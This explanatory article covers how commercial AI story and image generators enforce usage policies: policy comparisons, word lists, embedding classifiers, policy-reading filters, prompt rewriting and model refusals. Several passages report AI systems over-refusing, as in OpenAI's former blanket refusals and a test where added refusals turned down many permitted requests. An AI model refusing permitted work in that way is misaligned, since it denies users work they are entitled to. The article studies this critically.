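# Content filters and usage guidelines in commercial AI story and image generators, and how well they work

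## What do AI story and image generators do, and what must they keep out?

AI story generators write fiction on request, and AI image generators draw pictures. The user supplies a prompt, usually a few words or sentences and sometimes a photograph, and the program returns an output, such as the next passage of an adventure or a finished illustration. The companies that sell these programs do not want them to produce everything a customer might ask for, so they publish usage guidelines, which are rules on what users may ask for, generate and share. They enforce these rules largely with filters, which are automatic checks that stop a request or withhold a result.

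Filters make two kinds of mistakes. They over-block when they reject material that the rules allow, such as a battle scene in a historical novel, and under-block when they let through material that the rules forbid. Some companies admit to both. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studied the published policies of 14 generators in late 2024, quotes a help page for Anthropic's assistant Claude that warns of mistakes "through false positives or false negatives", meaning over-blocking or under-blocking.

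### How the programs produce text and pictures

A story generator runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that assigns probabilities to tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or symbols. Latitude, the company that makes the text adventure game AI Dungeon, likens this to a really sophisticated autocomplete. In the game, a token is about four characters, according to Latitude's help page *Playing AI Dungeon*.

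The comparison is fair but limited. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text. At each point, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. To continue a story, the game passes the text so far to the trained model, which calculates a probability for every possible next token. The game picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In an invented example, if the story so far ends with "The knight drew his", "sword" might get 80 percent, "dagger" 7 percent and "breath" 5 percent, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

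The program usually picks each token at random, weighted by those probabilities, because always taking the most likely token would tend to produce flat, repetitive prose. Players can alter parts of the procedure, as Latitude's *All About Advanced AI Settings* explains, but they cannot foresee the result, and two players who type the same line will soon get different stories. If the most likely token had a 90 percent chance at every step, a run of 50 tokens (about two sentences) would follow the most likely path only about once in 200 attempts.

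The model also receives more text than the player's last line. Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* lists standing instructions, plot notes and a running summary, and explains that the game cuts some of this material when the total grows too long. Every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in. For Kayra, a story model from 2023, the limit is 8,192 tokens, or very roughly 6,000 words, according to its maker, NovelAI. So a harmless sentence can lead to a grim continuation because of what happened twenty turns earlier, and a detail the player gave at the start can be cut from the text the model receives.

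The maker is not much better able to predict a given passage. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* dates from about six months into the test release of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that AI Dungeon then used. It describes one method, raising or lowering the odds of words on chosen lists, and Latitude admits there that it was "yet to scratch the surface" of controlling such a model. Models have since become far better at following instructions, but a maker still cannot list the outputs in advance, because the model generates them from billions of parameters and from prompts that no one has typed before.

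Most image generators use a method called diffusion. Developers take captioned pictures, add random visual noise to them, and train a model to estimate the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, like television static, and removes a little at each step, using the prompt to guide the estimates, until a picture remains. Some recent models divide the work into stages. According to *Refining Words in Pictures*, GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Z.ai, sets the layout in one stage and fills in the details in another.

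The same prompt gives a different picture when the starting noise changes. The prompt also leaves most details open. "A nurse at a window" doesn't specify the nurse's age or clothes, or the room, so the model fills them in from patterns in its training pictures. A user can therefore get a bloody or indecent picture without asking for one. In its summary of the study by Gao and colleagues, the University of Chicago reports users' complaints that identical requests sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Randomness may explain this, because a filter that checks finished pictures checks a different one each time.

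Thirteen of the 14 policies in that study disclaimed responsibility for the output, and many cited its unpredictability. DreamStudio, Stability AI's image service, told users that it could not "guarantee the suitability or appropriateness of the resulting images". Such a clause protects the company in court whether or not it is true, so how the generators work is better evidence that their output is unpredictable.

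### The main products in late 2026

AI Dungeon, NovelAI and Character.AI are dedicated story platforms. AI Dungeon was still on the market in December 2026, when *AI Dungeon Alternative* (Shailleen, 2026) promoted a rival game to its players. It is no longer purely a text game. Latitude's *AI Dungeon* listing in Apple's App Store advertises pictures made during play and gives an age rating of 12 and over. NovelAI also offers both stories and images, and it is more permissive than the rest of the market. Gao and colleagues excluded its users' forum from their research on complaints because they found that NovelAI enforced almost no content moderation.

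Character.AI, where users converse with invented characters, is being sold. Its owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million and intended to keep the platform running. A court hearing on the sale was set for 7 and 8 December. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of these chats. The company promised in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer.

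Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stability AI's services are image generators that began by making pictures from words but increasingly alter existing pictures. gen-ai.news' *Edit Model for V8* (2026) describes a model that Midjourney opened for public testing in August 2026, which edits an image according to plain-language instructions and accepts up to four reference images at once. This is a considerable change for filters because an uploaded photograph may show a real person.

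General assistants generate both stories and images, along with many other tasks. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Gao and colleagues found that many rules refer only to "content", without distinguishing text from images or conversation from creative writing. A rule that a company wrote to prevent dangerous advice may therefore also apply to a crime novel.

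### Three kinds of unwanted material

Policies forbid many things, including fraud, misinformation and copyright infringement. For stories and pictures, three kinds of material matter most: material that is illegal, material that harms a real person, and material that is lawful but offensive or unsuitable for some ages. These overlap somewhat, and in many places the law now covers the second kind too, but they are worth separating because each requires different things of a filter.

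Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which here includes synthetic images, is the clearest case of illegal material. No customer has a legitimate claim to it, and failing to block it even once is grave, so a company has reason to block anything close to it, even if that means refusing many harmless requests. A parent who wants a picture-book illustration of toddlers in a paddling pool may get an error message instead, and most people would accept that. But if the company applied the same caution to every unclothed adult, its customers could not make a picture in the manner of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus*. OpenAI's policy, which Gao and colleagues quote, also commits the company to reporting apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects such reports.

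Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. A filter cannot determine consent from the image alone. A picture of a woman in underwear may be an ordinary catalogue shot if she is invented or is a model who agreed to it, but it is abusive if someone

has put a colleague's face on the body without her knowledge. A filter that measures only how much skin is visible will score both pictures about the same. A stricter setting does not help much, because it blocks the catalogue shot along with the abusive image.

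Gore, erotica and slurs are mostly lawful, and whether they are acceptable depends on the reader and the purpose. An adult novelist writing about the American South under segregation may need a sheriff to use a racial slur for the scene to be honest. A twelve-year-old playing a fantasy game does not need the word, and neither does a user who wants a page of insults to send to a neighbour. A filter that looks only for the word cannot block the insults without also blocking the novel. Companies can partly solve the problem by setting different limits for different ages. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17; Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), quoting the Canadian broadcaster CTV, mentions stronger protections around romantic or sexual chats. Age limits depend on how well the company can tell which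 users are teenagers, and they do not distinguish the novelist from an adult who wants to insult a neighbour.

A single filter with one setting would therefore have to be very strict, account for identity and consent, and be flexible about context, all at once. Companies can run several checks side by side, but their published policies show little of this. Gao and colleagues found no difference in how the policies treated different violations, except that some legal violations might be reported to the authorities. The policies were vague about technical detail, so the systems themselves may well distinguish between violations more than the policies suggest.

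### How this differs from moderating social media

Companies that make AI generators borrow much of the structure of their content policies from social networks. Both kinds of company combine automatic detection with human review and suspend offenders' accounts. But a social network decides whether to leave up material that users have already made and uploaded, while a generator company produces the material on its own computers, so it can check the prompt before generating a picture and check the picture before anyone sees it.

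Gao and colleagues write that social networks take problematic material down, while generators try to avoid making or showing it. The user gets an error message or a blurred image instead. They also note that before election day in 2024, ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images connected with US political campaigns.

A social network can make rules for its users and punish them, but the maker of a generator can also retrain the model that produces the material. Five of the 14 tools in the study ran on models developed by their own companies, which said they were training the models to be safer, for instance by teaching them to refuse harmful instructions.

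Despite these advantages, generators lack a safeguard that social networks rely on heavily: users who come across something vile and report it. In a private session with an image generator, only the person who typed the prompt sees the output, and someone who wanted forbidden material and got it has no reason to complain. Only five of the 14 policies explained how users could report problematic output in general, beyond copyright complaints. Under-blocking can therefore go unnoticed until the material turns up somewhere else. Over-blocking is also hard to see, because a user whose picture was withheld by a filter may never learn what was in it, whereas the author of a deleted post can point to the post and argue about it.

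Responsibility is also less clear with generators than with social networks. People who upload a photograph to a social network generally know what it shows, but people who type a prompt only partly control the output. Even so, 12 of the 14 policies made users ultimately liable for both the prompt and the output. Many social networks let adults use personal filters to choose what sexual and violent material they see, while many of the generators in the study banned such material for everyone.

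Some products both generate pictures and host them. Midjourney and Firefly, for example, have galleries where users share what they have made. A picture shared there has passed the generator's checks, but it also needs the older kind of moderation, which deals with what users post. Twelve of the 14 policies had rules on how users may distribute or reuse their output, but the company has little practical means of enforcing them once a user has saved a picture and posted it on another site.

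## What do the platforms' written rules forbid?

Nearly every company that sells a general-purpose AI generator forbids sexual material involving children, intimate pictures of real people without their consent, and content meant to deceive or harass. Rules on adult nudity and violence vary far more. Midjourney forbids images of blood and of people in showers, while the company behind Grok has no general rule against nudity or gore.

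### What 14 sets of rules had in common in 2024

For the policy half of their study, Gao and colleagues chose 14 web-based tools from companies based in the United States. Two of the tools wrote text, five made images and seven did both. They left out Character.AI because a role-playing service might have different priorities. They saved 51 pages of terms, policies and help articles, most in September 2024 and those of Meta AI and xAI in December. At least two people read and labelled each document, and 44 of the 51 pages contained relevant rules.

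Only five tools had a separate acceptable use policy. Companies commonly scattered their rules across terms of service and help pages, so customers had to search for them. A single sentence might cover prompts, outputs and pictures that users uploaded to a gallery.

All 14 companies forbade users from bypassing the tool's restrictions. Thirteen had explicit rules about output, but only ten had explicit rules about input, which mostly repeated the output rules. Seven companies told users that they ran automatic checks, and five said that people reviewed material. Others may have done either without disclosing it.

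Gao and colleagues sorted the forbidden content into four families:

- harmful content, which endangers individuals, groups or public safety, whether or not it is illegal
- content that violates other people's rights, such as privacy or copyright
- misleading content
- content that is not appropriate for everyone, meaning sex and violence

Every tool except NovelAI had rules on all four. NovelAI, which sells largely unrestricted fiction, was also the only tool without explicit rules about output, but like the others it forbade bypassing restrictions.

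The researchers also looked for the companies' reasons for their rules and found little beyond general statements about safety and responsible development. For example, a novelist using a tool that bans gore could not tell from the policy whether the company was worried about lawsuits or about upsetting people.

### Where five image companies differed

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the guidelines of Stability AI, OpenAI, Midjourney, Microsoft and Adobe in mid-2024. All five banned harassment and hate, explicit nudity or sexuality, violence, and "shocking" content. Only OpenAI and Midjourney also banned nudity that was not explicit. OpenAI alone listed politics, public and personal health, and spam. Midjourney was the only one that did not explicitly mention illegal activity or deception.

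The comparison records only what each company mentioned on the page the researchers consulted, so some of the blanks are misleading, and the positive entries are more reliable. For OpenAI, the researchers used a help page about DALL-E 2, an older image generator, and found no rule on risks to minors. But OpenAI's general usage policy, which Gao and colleagues collected a few months later, did cover CSAM.

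### The rules in late 2026

Both studies are now partly out of date. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Adobe (2026) last revised its guidelines for generative features in May. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) dates from July 2025 and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) from December 2024. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* are undated, but ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, recorded in *Midjourney Community Guidelines* (2026) that the penalty clauses were in place on 11 September 2026.

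SpaceXSI (2026), formerly xAI, now publishes the policy for Grok, which is dated 14 August 2026. Elon Musk merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, and announced the new name in October after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

| Company | Sexual content (adults) | Violence | Real people | Minors |
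|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; has no general ban | Bans threats, terrorism and violence; has no general ban on gore | Requires consent if a likeness could pass as authentic | Bans sexualising under-18s and exposing them to graphic material |
| Google | Bans sexually explicit content, with possible artistic exceptions | Bans content that facilitates or incites violence | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and deceptive impersonation | Bans content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation |
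| Midjourney | Bans nudity and sexualised imagery | Bans gore, including blood and shootings | Bans images that could harass, defame or harm | Bans sexualising minors in any way |
| Adobe | Bans pornography and explicit nudity | Bans glorifying graphic violence or gore | Bans violating privacy or publicity rights | Bans nude or sexual depictions |
| Stability AI | Bans sexual acts; does not mention nudity | Bans extreme gore | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery and unauthorised impersonation | Bans CSAM and suggestive depictions |
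| SpaceXSI | Has no general ban | Bans promoting critical harm to human life; has no ban on gore | Bans undressing real people and pornographic likenesses | Bans sexualising or exploiting children |

OpenAI and SpaceXSI have no general ban on adult sexual content in these documents, but a company can still train its model to refuse a request that its policy does not forbid, or set a filter to block it. OpenAI also has a long separate document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) warns customers that, if they choose certain features or write suggestively, the dialogue may include "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence". The company admits users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission and promises age-appropriate controls where the law requires them. Stability AI, which has stricter rules on sexual content, accepts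 only adults.

The companies' rules on violence use different tests. Midjourney's depends on what a picture shows, and its list of gore includes severed limbs, cannibalism and blood. Adobe forbids users to "glorify" graphic violence, and Google forbids content that facilitates violence. A painting of the dead on the field at Waterloo would break Midjourney's rule if it showed any blood. It would satisfy Adobe's unless it celebrated the slaughter, and probably Google's too, since it is hard to see how it could facilitate violence today. Midjourney's test is the easiest of the three to apply, but it also rules out most war art.

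The rules about real people depend partly on whether the user supplies a picture or a name. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbids users to edit a picture of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. If the user only types a public figure's name, ChatGPT can often draw the person, and public figures who object must use a form to ask OpenAI to stop it. This leaves room for political cartoons, but it makes the people depicted responsible for objecting, and they may not know that the form exists. *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's safety report on a newer image generator, acknowledges that greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. OpenAI treats political, sexual and otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people as violations of its usage policies.

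All six companies forbid the sexualisation of children, and several go well beyond what is criminal. Adobe bans any depiction of a nude minor, which, read literally, includes the cherubs on a baroque ceiling. OpenAI's ban on "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" causes more trouble for fiction, because the company doesn't explain whose age counts. The phrase appears under a heading about teenagers' use of its products, so it probably refers to the user. If it refers to the character, an adult could not play through a story about a fifteen-year-old drummer boy in the American Civil War.

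### A painted nude under three rulebooks

Suppose an art teacher asks an image generator for an oil painting of a nude woman sitting by a window, as an example for a life-drawing class. The woman is an adult and is not based on a real person.

Midjourney's rules forbid nudity, which is the first item in the company's definition of adult content, and they make no exception for art. The rules also apply to images made privately, including hidden and deleted ones.

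Whether Adobe's rules allow the picture depends on the word "explicit", which the guidelines do not define. If it means that the genitals are visible, the teacher can use a pose that hides them, such as one with crossed legs. If it means that the picture is sexual, an ordinary life study should pass. The teacher can only find out which meaning Adobe intends by trying.

Google's rules probably permit the painting. Google bans sexually explicit content and gives the example of content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but the painting was made for neither. If a reviewer disagreed, the painting might still qualify for the exceptions Google says it may make for educational and artistic work. But the policy does not explain how to ask for an exception, and a filter that receives only the prompt and the picture cannot verify that the user teaches art. Filters can also be stricter than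 the rules they enforce, as Riccio and colleagues found when they tested image models.

If the teacher uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for her face on the nude without her consent, that breaks all three companies' rules. Google explicitly bans non-consensual intimate imagery, and Midjourney threatens "especially strict action" over sexualised images of real people. Adobe has no specific rule for this, so it would have to rely on its rules about privacy and explicit nudity.

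### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI has loosened its rules the most. The image guidelines that Riccio and colleagues read banned all nudity, shocking pictures, and content about politics or health. The current policy does not ban nudity as such or mention shocking content, but it still bans political campaigning. Its health rules are narrower, covering, for example, the promotion of self-harm or disordered eating and tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement. Some of the difference may be due to scope, since the older rules come from a help page for one image generator and the current policy has covered all of OpenAI's products since October 2025. But the company has also described a deliberate change.

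When ChatGPT gained a new image generator in March 2025, OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the change in an essay that month, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She gives the example of a user who asks the model to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian. The model used to refuse, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. OpenAI also decided against a complete ban on swastikas because they can be used to teach history. For users under 18, it chose the more cautious option whenever there was doubt. Before the change, ChatGPT turned down requests for public figures and for anything potentially violent or offensive, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates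 for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*.

The latest revision did not reverse this. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the changes concerning children and teenagers as clarifications. Most of the other changes are about matters such as national security and the use of OpenAI's models to train competitors.

Stability AI, by contrast, banned sexually explicit content in July 2025. Civitai, a site where people share image models, described the ban as a new restriction in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) and withdrew Stability AI's core models from its own image generator. Riccio and colleagues had already recorded a ban on sexual content at Stability AI, but they took it from the terms for a bot on the chat service Discord. The 2025 policy also applies to people who download a model and run it on their own computers. Stability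 AI cannot check what those people make, so it relies on their honesty and on the caution of sites like Civitai.

Grok's rules have also become stricter, at least on real people. xAI's January 2025 policy (xAI, 2025) already banned pornographic likenesses and the sexualisation of children. The current version adds an explicit ban on undressing real people or otherwise altering their images to put them in a sexual context. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) shows that this clause was in place by 12 July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI restricted Grok's editing of images of real people in January 2026 after widespread criticism.

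Midjourney's rules have mainly become more detailed. An earlier version of its *Community Guidelines* required content to be PG-13, the American film rating that warns parents of children under 13, and banned "adult content or gore" with little elaboration. The current version requires content to be "Safe For Work" and includes definitions. It gives a picture of someone being shot as an example of gore, although a PG-13 film can include a gunfight. It also has an explicit rule on minors, which Riccio and colleagues did not find in 2024.

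Google's December 2024 policy update changed the wording more than the rules. Gao and colleagues collected most of the policies they studied while the previous version, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), was in force. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google said it was simplifying the language and explicitly naming non-consensual intimate imagery, without adding new policies or changing enforcement.

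### Why "shocking" is hard to enforce

Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a picture shows a severed hand, but they may disagree on whether it is "shocking", because that depends on the viewer. Riccio and colleagues note that a picture that offends people in one country may be mundane in another, and that personal experience matters too. They find "deception" nearly as hard to define, because people differ over how much exaggeration or omission is acceptable.

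They also suggest that these American companies' rules reflect a Puritan inheritance of modesty and strictness. This may explain some of the unease about nudity, but comparing guidelines cannot test it. The explanation also fits the rules of 2026 rather poorly. Midjourney and SpaceXSI are both American, yet Midjourney objects to images of people in showers, while SpaceXSI has no general rule against nudity. A company's product and customers probably matter at least as much.

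Of the six companies, only Midjourney still uses the word "shocking", which it tries to clarify with a list of examples. Read literally, the list covers many ordinary pictures. It counts detached body parts of animals as gore, which would include the meat in a butcher's window. It also includes pestilence, which could rule out illustrations of the Black Death, and people in showers, which would rule out most shampoo advertisements. Midjourney presumably doesn't want to ban all such pictures, but reviewers have to use their own judgement to make exceptions, and two of them can reach different answers about the same picture.

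Companies still have reasons to keep some of their wording broad. They cannot predict what people will ask for, and OpenAI points out that people use its systems "in new ways every day". An attempt at a complete list would also show determined users what it had missed. Midjourney therefore reserves the right to act against anyone who violates the "spirit" of its guidelines, even if no specific rule applies. Broad rules also take less effort. Midjourney describes itself as a small team, and Jang admits that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)".

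Jang's essay mostly argues against giving in to that feeling. People can easily imagine the harm from a bad picture, but they don't notice the jokes and illustrations that a cautious rule prevented, so a company that considers only the worst case will forbid too much. Klyman raises a related problem in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), which examines the rules for the large general-purpose models that many products run on. These rules are hard to enforce, and enforcing them strictly can obstruct research and limit beneficial uses.

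Broad wording seems easiest to defend when a person is deciding whether to ban a user who keeps looking for loopholes. It suits an automatic filter much less well, because the filter has to block or pass each picture with no way to check what the user intended.

### Who is liable, and who can appeal

Most of the companies in the 2024 study made users liable for their prompts and the results. SpaceXSI's terms make users responsible for the output and also require them, as far as the law permits, to indemnify the company against claims, damages and legal fees arising from their use of the service. If a satirist publishes a picture made with Grok and the politician in it sues SpaceXSI, the company could try to make the satirist pay its legal fees. People who use Grok inside the social network X are subject to X's own terms instead.

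Users can still lose their accounts over a picture that gets through the filter. Midjourney warns that an input "not being automatically blocked does not necessarily mean that it is allowed". It acknowledges that innocent prompts sometimes produce unsuitable pictures and asks users to delete them. Anyone who tries to break the rules with its image editor faces suspension or a ban without a refund.

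Only five of the 14 tools that Gao and colleagues studied had a clearly stated way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals concerned account restrictions. The large companies now describe their procedures in more detail. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) invites appeals by email and promises to reverse a penalty if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, a page for British users, says the company aims to complete reviews within ten business days. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* says users can appeal through a link in the notice of restriction, and SpaceXSI accepts appeals by email against suspended or closed accounts. Midjourney's guidelines don't mention appeals. They say that the company's decision-making "is not a democracy", but that it takes feedback on moderation seriously.

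These procedures are of little use when a filter withholds an image, such as an art teacher's life study. OpenAI's list of penalties includes closed accounts, warnings and limits on sharing, but not withheld images, and Google's and SpaceXSI's appeals cover only accounts. In 2024, Stability AI's DreamStudio advised customers unhappy with a blurred image to try again with a different prompt.

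## How does a filter decide what to block?

Most filters convert a prompt or a picture into numbers, compute a score for each forbidden category, and block whatever scores above a threshold. Some newer filters instead give a language model the written policy and have it classify the content. A large service runs several checks on each request, some before generation and some after. The developers may also have trained the generator itself to avoid forbidden material.

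Suppose a novelist writing about the American Civil War asks for an illustration of a surgeon amputating a soldier's leg. The service may check the user's account, screen the prompt with a word list and a classifier, and have a language model rewrite it. The generating model may refuse the request. If it produces a picture, the service may check it, compare it with known illegal images, and penalize the user. Not every service uses all of these steps, and the order varies.

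### The account

Before processing a prompt, a service can check the user's account, which may include a stated age and a record of earlier violations, and then apply stricter settings or refuse access. This takes very little computing, but the service can't tell who is using the account, so a twelve-year-old on a parent's account gets the parent's settings. To check more thoroughly, the service can ask for an identity document or a photograph, which adults may be reluctant to give to a company that also stores their fiction.

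Many apps send their customers' requests to a model run by another company, which may see only the app's account and not know who the user is. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, asks apps to attach a stable identifier for each user. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt the whole app because of one customer.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a forbidden word. It is fast, costs almost nothing to run and always produces the same result for the same prompt. OpenAI's guide recommends blocking keywords associated with CSAM as one safeguard among several. The user usually gets an error message, which may name the word.

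A word list matches spelling, not meaning. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tried using word lists to find photographs of children by their captions. One entry in their longest list of 556, "brat", also matched "celebration". Matching only whole words avoids that mistake, but a filter with "shot" on its list will still block a request for a close-up shot of a daisy. AI Dungeon's players ran into this kind of error in 2021.

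Word lists also miss anything a user describes in unlisted words. *Moderator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why banning single words is not enough. The novelist's prompt might be blocked for "amputating", or pass because the list contains only "gore" and "blood", regardless of whether the picture is acceptable.

### How a classifier scores a prompt

A classifier estimates what the prompt is about. First, a program called an encoder splits the text into tokens and converts them into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the encoder so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "A surgeon removes a leg" and "an amputation in a field hospital" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close.

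Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, examined the encoder in Stable Diffusion, a widely used, downloadable image model. The encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and they found that the numbers for this marker summarise the whole prompt. Their classifier, a three-layer neural network far smaller than the image model, uses only those numbers.

One way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

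cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The answer is between −1 and 1, and a higher answer means a closer match.

An invented encoder that uses only three numbers might have (2, 1, 2) as its reference embedding for "graphic injury". The length of this embedding is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

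| Prompt | Embedding | Length | Dot product with (2, 1, 2) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon amputating a soldier's leg | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 12 + 2 + 6 = 20 | 20 ÷ 21 = 0.95 |
| A surgeon washing her hands | (3, 6, 2) | 7 | 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 | 16 ÷ 21 = 0.76 |
| A family picnic | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 | 0 ÷ 9 = 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter blocks only the amputation. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.7 to catch more gore, the filter also blocks the surgeon washing her hands. If the company raises it to 0.96, the amputation passes too. No threshold would separate the novelist's amputation from a picture of torture that also scored 0.95, because a threshold can only divide high scores from low ones.

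Stable Diffusion's safety checker uses cosine similarity to check finished pictures. It derives from CLIP, according to CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. CLIP converts both pictures and text into the same kind of embedding, so a program can compare a picture directly with a concept. The checker's code contains embeddings for a set of unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold.

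Most classifiers learn what to block from examples instead of using a fixed reference. People first label thousands of texts or pictures as acceptable or forbidden. The simplest classifiers multiply each number in the embedding by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total x into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the forbidden examples score high and the acceptable ones score low.

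OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that is free within usage limits. The current version, announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), accepts both text and pictures. It scores 13 categories separately, so a single scene can score high for both sex and violence. The CSAM classifier from Hive, a company that sells moderation tools, instead scores three classes, and the scores must add up to 1. Hive's sample result is 0.98 for CSAM, 0.01 for pornography and 0.01 for anything else.

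A score of 0 from OpenAI's moderation service can mean that the service did not check for that category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists seven of the 13 categories as text only, including hate, harassment and sexual material involving minors. If a developer submits a picture without text, the service returns a score of 0 for all seven. A developer who took that to mean "harmless" would let through a hateful cartoon.

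OpenAI's documentation also includes a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct, but whether to block the frame depends on the product. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions. It also warns that thresholds may need adjusting when it upgrades the classifier, so a novelist's prompt that passed last month could fail today even if the rules haven't changed.

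### Filters that read the policy

A policy may allow violence in historical material, such as a war film, but forbid it in threats. A classifier that gives violence a single score cannot apply that rule. A company could add a category for threats, collect examples and retrain the classifier, but it would have to do the same for each new exception. It is easier to write the rule down and give it to a language model.

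In this kind of filter, the model receives the policy, the prompt and any picture, and returns a verdict. Some models generate written reasoning first. For the novelist's request, the reasoning might be that the scene is historical and medical and does not celebrate the injury. To change how the filter treats surgery, the company can edit a sentence in the policy, but it still has to test whether the model follows the new wording.

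For ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026, OpenAI used safety classifiers to check requests before they reached the image generator. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the next version, describes a language model doing checks at that stage. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, and later the finished picture. OpenAI trained this model to reason about what the user intends and what the policies allow. OpenAI has since released version 2.6.

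The system also examines an uploaded picture and the prompt together, because an edit can be harmful even when the picture and the prompt are each harmless alone. For example, a filter that checked them separately would pass both a photograph of a colleague and the words "put her in a bikini".

These filters are still only as clear as their instructions, which may differ from the public rules. OpenAI's usage policies have no general ban on gore, yet its tests of Images 2.5 count some violent and gory pictures as violations. Its internal policy for images is therefore probably stricter than the public one, and the novelist can't look up whether an amputation is allowed.

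Filters that rely on a language model are slower. When Creţu and colleagues asked one, DeepSeek-V3, to judge captions and explain its answers, it took about seven seconds per caption, while a smaller model that examined the pictures took about a sixth of a second. DeepSeek-V3 cost only about four thousandths of a cent per caption. A seven-second wait before every turn would make a text adventure tedious, but someone waiting for a detailed illustration would hardly notice it.

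### Rewriting and refusal

Some image services use a language model to expand the prompt before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a more carefully planned picture. For the amputation, the model might add a bone saw, a bucket and a bloodstained apron, none of which the novelist mentioned. OpenAI also checks the input to the image generator, which can catch additions that a check on the original prompt alone would miss.

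A service can also rewrite unsafe prompts. Qi and colleagues' system alters the embedding of an unsafe prompt, removing the features that make it unsafe while keeping as much of the rest as it can. The user then gets a harmless picture instead of an error, which is helpful if the unsafe wording was accidental. But the novelist might get a surgeon standing beside a healthy soldier and conclude that the generator is bad at drawing. Unless the company tells users about the change, they cannot know that a filter altered their prompt, so they cannot complain about it.

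The generating model may also refuse a request. Developers train a language model on sample requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals, and adjust its parameters to make those responses more likely. In a chat assistant, the model also receives the earlier conversation, so its input may include three chapters of the novel when the novelist asks for the amputation scene. That context can show that a grisly request belongs to a serious book, or that an innocent-looking one continues something forbidden.

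A refusal is the most polite kind of block, because the assistant can explain the problem and offer to draw a permitted version of the scene. It takes little extra computation, since the model has to process the request anyway. But the model generates refusals with some randomness, so the same request may succeed on a second attempt. Refusals also block harmless requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports tests of the image generator added to ChatGPT that March. Adding refusals to the other filters stopped slightly more forbidden pictures but turned down considerably more permitted requests.

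### Checking the result

A filter that checks the finished picture can catch content the prompt didn't mention. If the novelist asked only for "a field hospital after Antietam" and the generator added a heap of severed limbs, the prompt would have passed every earlier test, but the output filter could still catch the limbs in the image. For video, OpenAI's Sora 2 ran safety models on the prompts, frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scenes.

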